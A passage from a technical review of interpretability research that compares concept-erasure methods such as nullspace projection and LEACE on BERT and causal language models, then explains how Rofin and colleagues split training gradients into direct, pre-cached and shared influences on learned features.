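| After erasure, with gold labels | 73.78 | 92.68 | 97.26 |

Erasing dependency labels cut BERT's accuracy from 94.12% to 7.05%, but removing 738 random directions cut it to 12.31%. The difference of about five points is weak evidence that BERT depends on the labels, and supplying the gold labels did not fully restore the accuracy. The evidence for part of speech is much stronger. Erasing fine tags lowered accuracy by 44 points more than removing random directions did, and erasing coarse tags lowered it by 28 points more.

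On hidden words, the procedure removed 820 directions for dependency, more than the vectors have. Accuracy was 4.67% after both the erasure and the random control, presumably because the vectors were empty and BERT predicted the same word every time. Elazar and colleagues warn against ranking the categories by the damage from erasing them, because the number of directions removed differs so much between categories.

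### Why equal means are enough

Much smaller edits can remove a label completely. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if every class has the same mean vector.

A linear classifier gives a vector $x$ the scores $b + Cx$, so its average scores over all determiners, for example, are the scores it would give the average determiner. For a convex loss, such as the one used to train language models, the average loss over the determiners is at least as high as the loss at those average scores. If all classes have the same mean, the average scores are also the same for every class, so the classifier can do no better than give every word the same scores, which amounts to guessing from the label frequencies. Conversely, if the means differ, some linear classifier can beat the constant guess.

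Mean projection makes the mean vectors of all labels equal in one step. For each label, it subtracts the mean of all other vectors from the mean of the vectors with that label, then deletes the resulting direction. This removes at most one direction per label.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) also makes the means equal, but it chooses the edit that changes the vectors least on average:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}} W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

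$\Sigma_{XZ}$ holds the covariances between the entries of the vectors and the labels. $W$ rescales the vectors so that their entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and $P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}$ keeps only the part of the rescaled vector that is correlated with the labels. The formula subtracts the mean, rescales the vector, keeps the correlated part, undoes the rescaling and subtracts the result from the original vector.

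An invented example with vectors of two numbers shows why the rescaling matters.

| Word | Original | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| these | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| this | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| dogs | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| dog | (−2, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |

The determiners have mean (1, 0) and the nouns have mean (−1, 0). Both methods move both means to (0, 0), so no linear classifier can tell the two classes apart. But the first number also helps distinguish plural from singular. "These" and "this" originally differ by (2, 2). Mean projection reduces the difference to (0, 2), while LEACE preserves it. The mean squared change is 2 for mean projection and 1 for LEACE.

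The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. If half the determiners lay at −2 along some direction, half at 2, and the nouns at 0, the class means would be equal, but a feed-forward step could still separate the classes. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can block every non-linear classifier without badly damaging the vectors, unless we know in detail how the data are generated.

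### The BERT experiment with smaller edits

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment with all three methods. Their results for visible words show how much of the damage in the original experiment came from the erasure method.

| Word accuracy (%) | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
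|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 94.12 | 94.12 | 94.12 |
| Nullspace projection | 8.74 | 14.60 | 72.95 |
| Random, same number of directions | 4.67 | 4.86 | 90.21 |
| Mean projection | 79.49 | 65.39 | 86.87 |
| LEACE | 86.82 | 70.96 | 90.18 |
| Random, same number as LEACE | 93.71 | 94.01 | 93.95 |

Erasing dependency labels with LEACE lowers the score by about 7 points instead of 87. Erasing fine part of speech now does the most damage, at 23 points. Fine part of speech and dependency have nearly the same number of labels (45 and 41), so the number of directions can't explain the difference. The fine tags also distinguish forms such as singular and plural nouns, which may be why they matter so much more than the coarse tags. The order is the same on hidden words, where BERT's score falls from 56.98% to 48.20% after erasing dependency, 37.60% after erasing fine part of speech and 50.44%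 after erasing coarse part of speech.

In this rerun, nullspace projection failed the random control for dependency and fine part of speech, since removing random directions did even more harm. The control was not quite fair, because the 779 directions that nullspace projection removed for dependency overlapped and reduced the number of independent directions in the vectors by only 629. Random directions hardly ever overlap in this way, so removing 779 of them wipes out a vector of 768 numbers.

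The two gentler methods, mean projection and LEACE, both reduced the accuracy of a dependency probe to 14.33%, close to the 11.44% from always guessing the most common label. But mean projection reduced BERT's performance by 3 to 7 points more than LEACE did across the three categories. All these figures come from a single run.

Gold labels brought accuracy back up to about 97% after LEACE, above the original 94.12%. On hidden words they raised it to between 64% and 67%, well above the original 57%, because the correct tag is a strong hint about the answer, and BERT didn't have that hint before the erasure. The control can therefore make up for damage unrelated to the label, so full recovery is weaker evidence than it seems.

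Erasing one kind of information can also remove another. Acevedo and colleagues found that removing the average vector for syntax (the syntactic centroid) made paraphrases less similar, but removing the average vector for meaning left sentences with the same grammar as similar as before. They suggest that removing syntax may also remove information that matters for meaning, such as where a noun stands relative to the verb.

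### Most of the damage is to function words

An average over all words obscures large differences between classes. Elazar and colleagues used nullspace projection to erase coarse part of speech, then scored predictions of the hidden words separately for each class. The table shows six of the twelve classes.

| Class of the hidden word | Accuracy before (%) | After random removal (%) | After erasure (%) |
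|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 78.01 | 72.94 | 4.28 |
| Particle | 96.40 | 95.71 | 18.74 |
| Determiner | 82.29 | 83.53 | 16.64 |
| Pronoun | 70.29 | 61.93 | 33.23 |
| Verb | 46.72 | 44.85 | 34.99 |
| Noun | 42.91 | 38.94 | 34.26 |

BERT often replaced function words with content words, such as "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, the number for which BERT predicted a noun or verb rose from 200 to 3,982.

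The size of the classes may explain this result. Identifying the missing word as a determiner leaves only a few candidates, with "the" a good guess, whereas identifying it as a noun leaves thousands, and BERT needs other information to choose among them. Having so few determiners also makes the result harder to interpret because, as with the cluster of determiners in Llama 2, the damage may reflect the word "the" as much as the grammatical category.

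Elazar and colleagues also erased single distinctions. Erasing the distinction between determiners and everything else lowered accuracy over all hidden words from 56.98% to 51.04%. Erasing the one between nouns and everything else lowered it only to 55.79%, barely below the random controls, which scored between 56.05% and 56.49%.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found the same concentration with LEACE. Accuracy fell by 67.65 points on determiners and 60 on conjunctions, did not change on verbs, and rose by 0.85 points on nouns. But these percentages imply that the test included very few words. The smallest counts that fit them are 34 determiners, 117 nouns, 52 verbs, 5 conjunctions and 2 pronouns. If those counts are right, BERT got 30 determiners right before erasure and only 7 after, which is hard to attribute to chance, but the drops on conjunctions and pronouns amount to only three words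 and one word. Average accuracy before erasure, weighted by these counts, is about 57%, so this test apparently used hidden words too.

### Which layer matters

All the figures so far come from erasing a label at BERT's last layer, with no later layers to restore it. If a researcher erases it earlier, later layers may recover it. Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech at one layer at a time and trained new probes on every later layer.

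When the words were visible, later layers recovered most of the erased part-of-speech information. Probes on those layers scored only 6 to 13 points lower than usual after an erasure in any of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points lower after an erasure further up. When the words were hidden, early erasure did lasting harm. After Elazar and colleagues erased the tags at layer 2, the probes above reached only 32.7% to 42.1%, compared with 31.76% for always guessing the most common tag. The results probably differ because much of a visible word's identity survives the erasure, and the word nearly determines its tag. For a hidden word, BERT has to infer the tag from the context.

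The effect of erasure on word prediction also depends on whether the word is visible. For hidden words, erasing coarse part of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and again at layer 12, although probes predicted the tags accurately only towards the last layers. For visible words, erasure did the most damage at layer 11, where it did 41 points more damage than random removal, although a probe could predict the tags with over 80% accuracy at every layer.

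Belrose and colleagues repeated the layer test on visible words with 18 tags. LEACE had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. Nullspace projection had its largest effect at layer 6. But its 20 rounds removed 360 dimensions, compared with 17 for LEACE, so the damage at that layer may have little to do with part of speech.

A late peak is partly expected, since an erasure near the top leaves the model few layers in which to recover. But this can't fully explain the peak at layer 11, because in Elazar and colleagues' experiments the same erasure at layer 12, with no later layer to repair it, reduced performance by only 28 points more than random removal did.

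### Probe accuracy and use

Elazar and colleagues compared probe accuracy with the damage from erasure for six properties and found a rank correlation of only 0.085. This suggests that probe accuracy can't replace erasure for ranking how much a model relies on each category, though six points are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. For example, a probe on BERT's last layer identified the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but erasing this information slightly raised word accuracy, from 94.00% to 94.21%. BERT may have finished using the information by the last layer, because in the hidden-word test erasing it did the most harm in layers 5 and 7.

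*Probing via Prompting* reports a related test on GPT-2 Small, a causal model. For each property, the researchers found the 96 attention heads, out of 144, that best supported a probe for it. They then removed those heads and measured the loss on ordinary text. The loss was 3.42 for the intact model and 6.94 with 96 random heads removed.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Loss after removing its heads |
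|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 94.28 | 7.21 |
| Named entity type | 93.81 | 7.64 |
| Coreference | 90.54 | 7.39 |
| Phrase type | 86.66 | 7.17 |
| Semantic role | 85.46 | 7.04 |

Part of speech is the easiest property to read, but removing the heads that support it does only the third most damage. This ranking deserves little weight, because removing two thirds of the heads ruins the model whichever ones they are, and the choice of property changes the loss by only 0.6. The heads also do more than support the property.

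Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, compared how easily a probe can read a label with how much the model uses it, without removing anything. They took the gradient of the next-token loss at a layer, which gives the directions in which a small change to the vector would alter the loss most. They then measured what share of the squared gradient fell within a probe's directions, relative to a random subspace of the same size, and subtracted the result for a control probe trained on random labels. In two Pythia models trained for 143,000 steps, this measure mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000 for part of speech and dependency relations, then declined but stayed positive, while probe performance usually kept rising. So a label can become easier to read while the loss becomes less sensitive to its directions.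 As with attribution patching, though, a small gradient doesn't rule out a large effect from removing the information.

### Scrubbing every layer

Later layers can rebuild an erased label, so erasing it once may underestimate how much the model depends on it. Belrose and colleagues therefore erased part of speech at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fitted LEACE to the first layer's input, edited that input, and ran the layer on it. They then repeated these steps at each later layer, fitting LEACE to the input that resulted from the earlier edits. Fitting LEACE for every layer in advance on the intact model might fail, because each erasure changes the vectors that later layers receive.

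They scrubbed seven causal models, using about 4.2 million tokens to fit the erasure and a similar number to test it. The tags came from spaCy, which labels text automatically. The table gives the loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions. The unigram baseline predicts each token from its overall frequency alone.

| Model | Intact | Random erasure | Part of speech scrubbed | Unigram baseline |
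|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |

The contrast with random erasure is large in every model, and Belrose and colleagues conclude that causal models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. The result is convincing evidence that these directions matter, but it has a serious problem as a measure of how much the tags contribute to the model's predictions, because three of the scrubbed Pythia models do worse than the baseline that ignores context.

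An ideal predictor's loss would never get that high, because however little it knew about the context, it could fall back on word frequencies. The scrubbed model can't do this, because its weights were trained on vectors that contain part of speech. Without that information, each layer receives inputs unlike any it was trained on and passes distorted results to the next, and the model assigns high probabilities to the wrong tokens. The increase from 0.90 to 2.79 in Pythia 160M therefore reflects both the missing information and the malfunction that removing it causes. Retraining the model on scrubbed vectors would help separate the two, since the remaining increase in loss would reflect the information the model can't do without. Belrose and colleagues suggest scrubbing during training, but as a way to constrain models, and they leave it to future work.

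The random control doesn't settle this either. It removes the same number of directions, but a random 17 out of 768 contain about 2% of a vector's variance on average. The directions that separate word classes probably contain much more, so removing them changes the vector more. A control matched for variance would be stricter. The damage also depends on the erasure method. An older method that doesn't adjust for correlations between features raised Pythia 160M's loss to 3.53.

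Belrose and colleagues edited each layer's input just after normalisation, which appears to leave the residual stream unchanged. If so, the embedding of "the" still reaches the unembedding directly, and the experiment doesn't test how much the prediction depends on that route.

### Narrower categories in a small translation model

Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, used the same procedure to erase categories much narrower than part of speech. They trained a small transformer from scratch, with three layers to encode an English sentence and three to generate either a Japanese translation or a logical formula. In training, phrases like "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table". They then tested whether the model could handle such phrases elsewhere, as in "The friend gave the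 girl in the room a hat".

The full model translated 47.0% of these sentences correctly. Kumon and Yanaka also found a subnetwork, a subset of the model's weights, that translated 91.4% correctly. Scrubbing all information about phrase boundaries reduced the subnetwork's accuracy to almost zero both in translation and in producing logical formulas. Scrubbing all dependency labels reduced accuracy to almost zero only for logical formulas.

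Scrubbing only the phrase boundaries around modified indirect objects did much less harm, although a model that solved the task by grammatical rule would need that information. Kumon and Yanaka infer that the subnetwork relies partly on some other solution. In a second test, where the phrase modified the subject, scrubbing the boundaries around modified direct objects improved accuracy considerably. A model can thus use a category in a way that lowers its accuracy, so a rise in accuracy after scrubbing can also be a sign of use.

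As a control, they checked whether a linear classifier could still translate individual content words from the scrubbed vectors. For the subnetwork, the classifier's accuracy was 87.9% before scrubbing, 83.8% after removing phrase boundaries and 89.3% after removing dependency labels, so scrubbing left most word meanings intact.

Their check that the grammar was gone is less convincing. They report the share of sentences in which a probe labelled every word correctly, which was 0% in almost all cases and 9.7% at most. But a probe that got 80% of words right would label only about 11% of ten-word sentences perfectly if its errors were independent. In the main results, they also count an output as wrong if it contains a single error, which makes moderate damage look total.

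### Erasing position

LEACE also works for numerical labels when the aim is to block linear regression instead of classification. It could erase a token's relative position in a story, though some of the information could survive if the model represents position along a curve, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does with character counts.

Erasure studies of position in causal models have instead looked at a token's place in the input, and they used other methods to find the directions to remove. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) deleted the two main positional directions at the input of every layer and before the unembedding. In GPT-2 models, these directions came from the learned position vectors. Pythia models have no such vectors, so Wang fed them random tokens, averaged the middle-layer vectors at each position, and took the two directions along which these averages varied most.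 The table gives the increase in loss on ordinary text, in nats (the unit of a loss computed with natural logarithms).

| Model | Two positional directions deleted | Two random directions deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pythia 160M | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 9.3 | 0.0 |

These results do not show that Pythia depends on position and GPT-2 hardly does. In the Pythia models, deleting the two directions in which ordinary vectors vary most also raised the loss by 3.8 to 8.2. The positional directions may overlap with these, in which case much of the damage would have little to do with position. In GPT-2, two directions are probably too few to contain all the positional information, and what remains may be enough for the model.

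*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) identifies five heads in GPT-2 Small's early layers whose outputs vary with position. Removing a 20-dimensional positional subspace that early heads write to raised the loss by 0.0117 nats, compared with 0.0003 and 0.0011 for two controls. The effect is specific to position but tiny, and the test covers only what these heads add, not the position vectors themselves.

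Later layers may also be able to rebuild position after an erasure. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) describes a causal model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained without position vectors. It predicted text about as well as a standard model or slightly worse in every part of the input. A causal model can get position from its attention pattern, because a token at position 10 can attend to ten tokens and a token at position 100 to a hundred. An encoder lacks this cue. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) reports that RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, had a perplexity of 354.0 when trained without position vectors, compared with 4.3 for the normal version. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing among. Removing position from a causal model's input is therefore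 a poor test of whether the model uses position, and erasing it at a single layer may be a poor test for the same reason.

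## Tracing which training signal produced a feature

Erasing part of speech from a trained model shows how much its predictions depend on that information, but not why the model learned it. The reason seems obvious for a feature that helps predict the next token. Rofin and colleagues developed their method to explain the features that don't. They call a feature useless for next-token prediction, or NTP-useless, if an optimal predictor could do without it. The same feature can be NTP-useless at one position and useful at another. The method's figures measure influence, not contribution or dependence.

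### Splitting the gradient

The total loss $L$ is the sum of the losses $L_j$ at all positions. Its gradient $\nabla L$ measures how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases, and a training step moves the weights in the opposite direction. We fix one position $i$ and one layer $k$, for example "the" in "Janet will back the bill" after layer 2. In this example, $L_i$ is the loss for predicting "bill".

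To separate the routes by which the losses reach the weights, Rofin and colleagues use a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a value as a constant when computing gradients. It changes neither the value nor the loss. Let $L_j^{\mathrm{sg}}$ be the loss at position $j$ with a stop-gradient on the vector at "the". Its gradient leaves out every route through that vector, so subtracting it from the full gradient leaves only those routes. The three parts are

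$$\begin{aligned}
\text{direct} &= \nabla L_i - \nabla L_i^{\mathrm{sg}} \\
\text{pre-cached} &= \sum_{j \ne i} \left(\nabla L_j - \nabla L_j^{\mathrm{sg}}\right) \\
\text{shared} &= \sum_j \nabla L_j^{\mathrm{sg}}
\end{aligned}$$

In the pre-cached part, only the losses at later positions contribute. The vector at "the" can't affect the losses at "Janet", "will" or "back", so those terms are zero. When we add the three parts, every stopped gradient appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so they cancel and leave $\sum_j \nabla L_j = \nabla L$. The split is therefore exact for any model.

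We can illustrate the calculation with an invented model that has a single weight $\theta$. The vector at "the" is one number, $r = 2\theta$. The vector at "bill" is $s = \theta + r$, where attention adds $r$. The target for both is 4, and each loss is half the squared error. At $\theta = 1$, $r = 2$ and $s = 3$.

| Loss at | Full gradient | Gradient with the stop at "the" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
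| the | −4 | 0 | −4 (direct) |
| bill | −3 | −1 | −2 (pre-cached) |
| Total | −7 | −1 (shared) | −6 |

When "bill" needs a larger $\theta$ for its own sake, the vector at "the" changes too, because both use the same weight.

In a real transformer, some of the signal from the immediate next token is also shared. To predict "bill", later layers at "the" can attend to "back". Some of the gradient then flows down through the vector at "back" and reaches the same early weights without passing through the vector at "the". A low direct influence therefore doesn't prove that the loss on the next token contributed little to a feature.

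### Feature mismatch and influence

The next step is to relate these gradients to one feature. Let $\theta^*$ be the weights of the finished model and $w$ the feature direction. The feature mismatch is half the squared difference between the feature's current and final values on a text:

$$R(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\langle w, r_{\theta} \rangle - \langle w, r_{\theta^*} \rangle\right)^2$$

If the determiner feature at "the" is 0.5 now and 2.5 in the finished model, the mismatch is 2. The influence of a gradient part $G$ is the rate at which the mismatch changes as the weights move along $G$, which equals an inner product:

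$$I(G) = \frac{d}{d\varepsilon} R(\theta + \varepsilon G)\Big|_{\varepsilon = 0} = \langle \nabla R, G \rangle$$

A positive influence means that the training step brings the feature closer to its final form. Moving along $G$ would increase the mismatch, so plain gradient descent, which takes the step $-\eta G$ with step size $\eta$, lowers it by about $\eta I$.

Suppose a model has two weights and the gradient of the mismatch is (1, 0.5).

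| Part | Gradient | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | (0.4, 0) | 1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4 |
| Pre-cached | (0.1, 0.2) | 1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Shared | (0.2, −0.4) | 1 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0 |
| Whole gradient | (0.7, −0.2) | 0.6 |

With a step size of 0.01, the mismatch falls by about 0.006, and two thirds of that drop comes from the direct part. The shared part is the longest of the three vectors, but it has no influence because its effects on this feature through the two weights cancel. The size of a gradient is therefore a poor guide to its influence on a particular feature.

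Influence is measured in squared units of the feature, so doubling the length of $w$ quadruples all three values but leaves their proportions unchanged. Comparing the direct and pre-cached influence on one feature is therefore safer than comparing the raw influence on "determiner" with that on "position".

### Adding up a whole training run

At the end of training, the mismatch is zero by definition. If every step is small, the reductions along the way should add up to the mismatch at the start:

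$$R(\theta_0) \approx \eta \sum_t \left(I_{\text{direct}} + I_{\text{pre-cached}} + I_{\text{shared}}\right)$$

Rofin and colleagues call each of the three sums over training an integrated influence. Each step uses a different batch of texts, so the relation can hold only on average over texts. The finished model is always the target, even if it is worse in some respect than an earlier version. If a feature was strong halfway through training and then faded, the signal that weakened it has a positive influence.

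This relation holds for plain gradient descent, but the researchers trained their models with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large its gradients have been. That measure depends on the square of the full gradient, so running Adam on each part separately would give steps that don't sum to the actual step. Suppose that in the first step the three parts of one weight's gradient are 3, 1 and 0. Adam divides the total, 4, by its magnitude, also 4, and moves the weight by $\eta$. Separate runs of Adam would move it by $\eta$ for the direct part and $\eta$ for the pre-cached part, a total of $2\eta$.

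To avoid this, Rofin and colleagues keep a separate running average of the gradient, $m^{(c)}$, for each part $c$, but apply the same scaling to all of them:

$$m_t^{(c)} = \beta_1 m_{t-1}^{(c)} + (1 - \beta_1) \nabla L_{(c)}, \qquad \text{step}^{(c)} = -\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{\hat{v}_t} + \epsilon} \cdot \frac{m_t^{(c)}}{1 - \beta_1^t}$$

Here $\hat{v}_t$ comes from the full gradient, $\beta_1$ sets how slowly old gradients fade, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The steps in the example are now 0.75$\eta$, 0.25$\eta$ and 0. Since this formula already includes the minus sign of the step, the inner product with $\nabla R$ is negative when the feature improves, and we have to reverse its sign to keep the convention.

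The running averages matter because old gradients usually make up most of an Adam step. In *A Step Towards Forgetting*, Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026) used the same kind of shared scaling to split Adam steps into contributions from the current gradient and the stored ones. They trained three small language models on one classification task and then on another. In all 13 runs they analysed step by step, the stored gradients on balance pushed probability away from the first task's answers, while the current gradients pushed it back towards them. Influences computed from the current gradient alone could therefore have the wrong sign.

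Because the scaling is shared, a noisy pre-cached signal would increase $\hat{v}_t$ and so shrink the direct part's steps, but the method would record this only as a smaller direct influence.

The researchers compute all this at every batch of the second training run, which needs the finished model's directions and feature values. That run must repeat the first exactly, or it would produce a different model and the saved directions might be wrong for it. Each position and layer needs its own stop-gradient.

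*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) looks for the training texts that did most to produce attention heads and sparse-autoencoder features. In Pythia-70M, for example, the top texts for one feature contained mathematical notation. The influences instead concern which part of the loss mattered.

### Training with part of the signal blocked

Influence describes one training run as it happened. Another approach is to block part of the training signal and see whether the feature still develops.

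Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, introduced myopic training to distinguish two explanations for why a model's vectors contain information about later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something now because a later prediction will need it. In breadcrumbs, the features that help with the next token happen to help later as well. In a myopic model, attention can use earlier vectors as usual, but the loss at one position doesn't train the model to make the vectors at earlier positions more useful. Myopic training therefore doesn't reward pre-caching, though the model can still have breadcrumbs.

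They first tested a task designed to require pre-caching. Each position received a random number $x$. The target was usually that number, but with probability $p$ it was the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. A two-layer model can solve this by computing the sine at every position in advance. With $p = 0.3$, the normal model had a loss of 0.003 and the myopic one 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. On ordinary text the difference was small. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 when it could not use earlier tokens. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small language models do, though their results for Pythia suggest that pre-caching matters more in larger ones.

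To block the shared signal, Rofin and colleagues use untied training, which gives the model one set of weights up to a chosen position $m$ and another set after it. The second set still attends to the keys and values that the first set produces, so later losses can train the first set through attention. Making training myopic as well prevents this, so the first set learns nothing from the text after $m$.

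These ablations don't correspond exactly to the three influences. Myopic training blocks the routes from every loss to every earlier vector, including many that count as shared for "the". It also produces a different model, which may learn another way to do the task. An ablation therefore tests whether a feature can develop without a signal, while influence measures the signal's effect when it was present.

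The two versions of myopic training also differ in where they stop the gradients. Wu and colleagues stop them before the keys and values, so the loss at a later token can still train the weights that compute keys and values from earlier vectors. Rofin and colleagues describe stopping them after the keys and values. Taken literally, this means those weights learn only from each token's attention to itself. If their code works this way, their myopic models lose more than pre-caching, and comparing them with normal models may overstate the importance of pre-caching.

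### Two tasks with known solutions

Rofin and colleagues tested their account on two artificial tasks in which it is clear where a feature is useful. Both start with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, followed by ten tokens that depend on the first ten. Take the opening

A B A C A B B C C A

In *Majority*, the second half repeats the most frequent token, which is A. In *Conditioned Majority*, it repeats the token that most often came right after an A, which is B. If tokens tie, any of them can appear.

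One attention head that averages over the opening can solve *Majority*. The feature of interest is "the most frequent token so far". In *Conditioned Majority*, the first layer has to mark each position that follows an A so that the second can count the tokens at those positions. The feature of interest is that mark, "the preceding token is A".

Neither feature helps during the first nine tokens, because the next token is random. The researchers trained two-layer models from ten random starting points under each of four conditions. The table gives the accuracy on the first token of the second half.

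| Training | *Majority* | *Conditioned Majority* |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Untied | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Myopic | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Myopic and untied | 0.96 | 0.76 |

As the argument predicts, blocking pre-caching prevents the models from learning the two-step solution, while blocking only the shared signal does no harm. The loss on the second half can still train the marks through attention in the untied model, whereas no loss in the myopic model trains them for their later use. The myopic models still do far better than random guessing, perhaps because the most frequent token overall is often the right answer too.

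Probes for the two features during the opening did worst when both signals were blocked, and restoring either signal improved their performance. A feature can therefore develop where it is useless if it is useful elsewhere, but it does so much less reliably when the other two signals are blocked.

The influences agree with this only in part. In *Majority*, the feature's influence was mostly shared during the opening and switched to direct at the tenth token, where the feature starts to help with the next prediction. In *Conditioned Majority*, the influence on the marks was mainly pre-cached in the untied model, as expected, but the normal model showed no clear pattern. Rofin and colleagues suspect that shared gradients led the normal model to a less robust shortcut. They may be right, but for this task the expected pattern appeared only after they had changed how the model was trained, and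 not in the normal model, which is the one that resembles a language model.

### Othello

Othello is a board game in which two players take turns placing tiles on an 8 × 8 board and capture each other's tiles by trapping them between their own. A transformer trained only to predict legal moves, which are written as a list of squares, develops features for who owns each square. Some squares don't affect which moves are legal next. To identify them, Rofin and colleagues switched the owner of one occupied square at a time. They counted the square as useful for the next prediction if the legal moves changed, and as useless otherwise.

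They trained a six-layer model on 5.12 million random games. In every layer, probes recovered the useful squares better than the useless ones, and the gap grew with depth. They then computed influences for the 16 central squares at every fourth move, using the same feature direction for a square whether it was useful or useless at the time. The table gives the 95% confidence intervals for the integrated influences.

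| Influence | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless squares, the interval for direct influence includes zero, while those for pre-cached and shared influence are entirely positive. This fits the explanation that the model learns these squares because they matter later in the game or in other positions. Most of the influence seems to come from the shared signal, whose interval has a midpoint of 6.4, compared with 1.8 for the pre-cached signal.

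The combined influence is higher for useful squares, by 8.4 comparing midpoints. The direct part differs by 8.6, and the differences in the other two parts nearly cancel. The split is more informative here than the total, because the total should roughly equal the mismatch at the start of training. That mismatch is larger for features that end up with larger values, so the higher total for useful squares may largely repeat the probe results.

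All these figures come from one trained model, so the intervals can't reflect how much the influences would vary between training runs. Results from neighbouring squares in the same network are also hardly independent. Rofin and colleagues also looked at individual squares and moves. Direct influence seemed to matter less relative to pre-cached influence later in the game, but they found these results noisy and say firm conclusions would need more experiments.

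The results of myopic training are consistent with the influences. The myopic model's training was less stable, it never matched the normal model's performance, and probes recovered much less of the board from it.

### First-order errors can accumulate

The sum of influences is a first-order approximation that treats the mismatch as changing at a constant rate throughout each training step, which introduces a systematic error. Suppose a feature moves from 0 to its final value of 2, so the initial mismatch is 2. If the feature moves in $n$ equal steps and depends linearly on the weights, the estimated reduction is $2 + 2/n$, which is 4 for a single step, 2.5 for four steps and 2.002 for a thousand.

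Real training is less smooth. If the feature also jumps up or down by about 0.1 at each of a thousand steps, the estimate is about 7, although the mismatch still falls by only 2. This is because each jump, in either direction, adds half its square to the estimate. The excess goes mainly to the part of the gradient that causes most of the jumps, so it can distort each part's share as well as the total.

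Errors of this kind can be very large. In *LCA*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) used the same kind of sum to divide the fall in training loss among a network's weights. In small image classifiers trained with Adam, the first-order sums overestimated the fall by 75% to 973%. They corrected this by computing the gradient at the start, middle and end of each step and averaging the three with weights 1, 4 and 1, using smaller intervals where necessary. This cut the error in the Adam runs to less than 0.1%, but it at least doubles the computation.

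Ruscio and colleagues give more recent evidence from language models. Their first-order estimates were mostly accurate for single steps. In one sample of steps from Pythia and SmolLM2, the estimate accounted for most of the change in 17 of 19 large increases in the old task's loss. But the errors accumulated over 128 steps. In one Pythia run, the estimates summed to a 0.46-nat fall in the loss from probability leaking to tokens outside the old answers, but that loss rose by 0.14 nats. In all 13 runs, the sum underestimated the final value, which is the same direction of error that Lan and colleagues found.

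Neither study measured feature mismatch, so these percentages don't apply to it, but they do show that a small learning rate doesn't by itself justify the approximation. Rofin and colleagues do not report whether their influences added up to the initial mismatch. Checking this would take little extra work, since the second run already computes the mismatch at every batch. A large discrepancy would be a reason to repeat the calculation with midpoints. A close match would rule out a large error in the total, but the three parts could still contain errors that cancel.

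### Directions that move during training

The method measures a feature along its final direction throughout training, but the model may first represent the feature along a different one. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) examined the directions of sparse-autoencoder features in Pythia-410M at different stages of training and found that they drifted towards their final directions in phases.

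Suppose direct learning first creates a determiner feature at right angles to its final direction, and the shared signal later rotates it to that direction. The final probe can't detect the feature before the rotation, so the integrated influence attributes nearly all of it to the shared signal, even though direct learning created it. The integrated influence therefore explains how the feature reached its final direction, which may differ from how the model first learned to distinguish determiners from other words.

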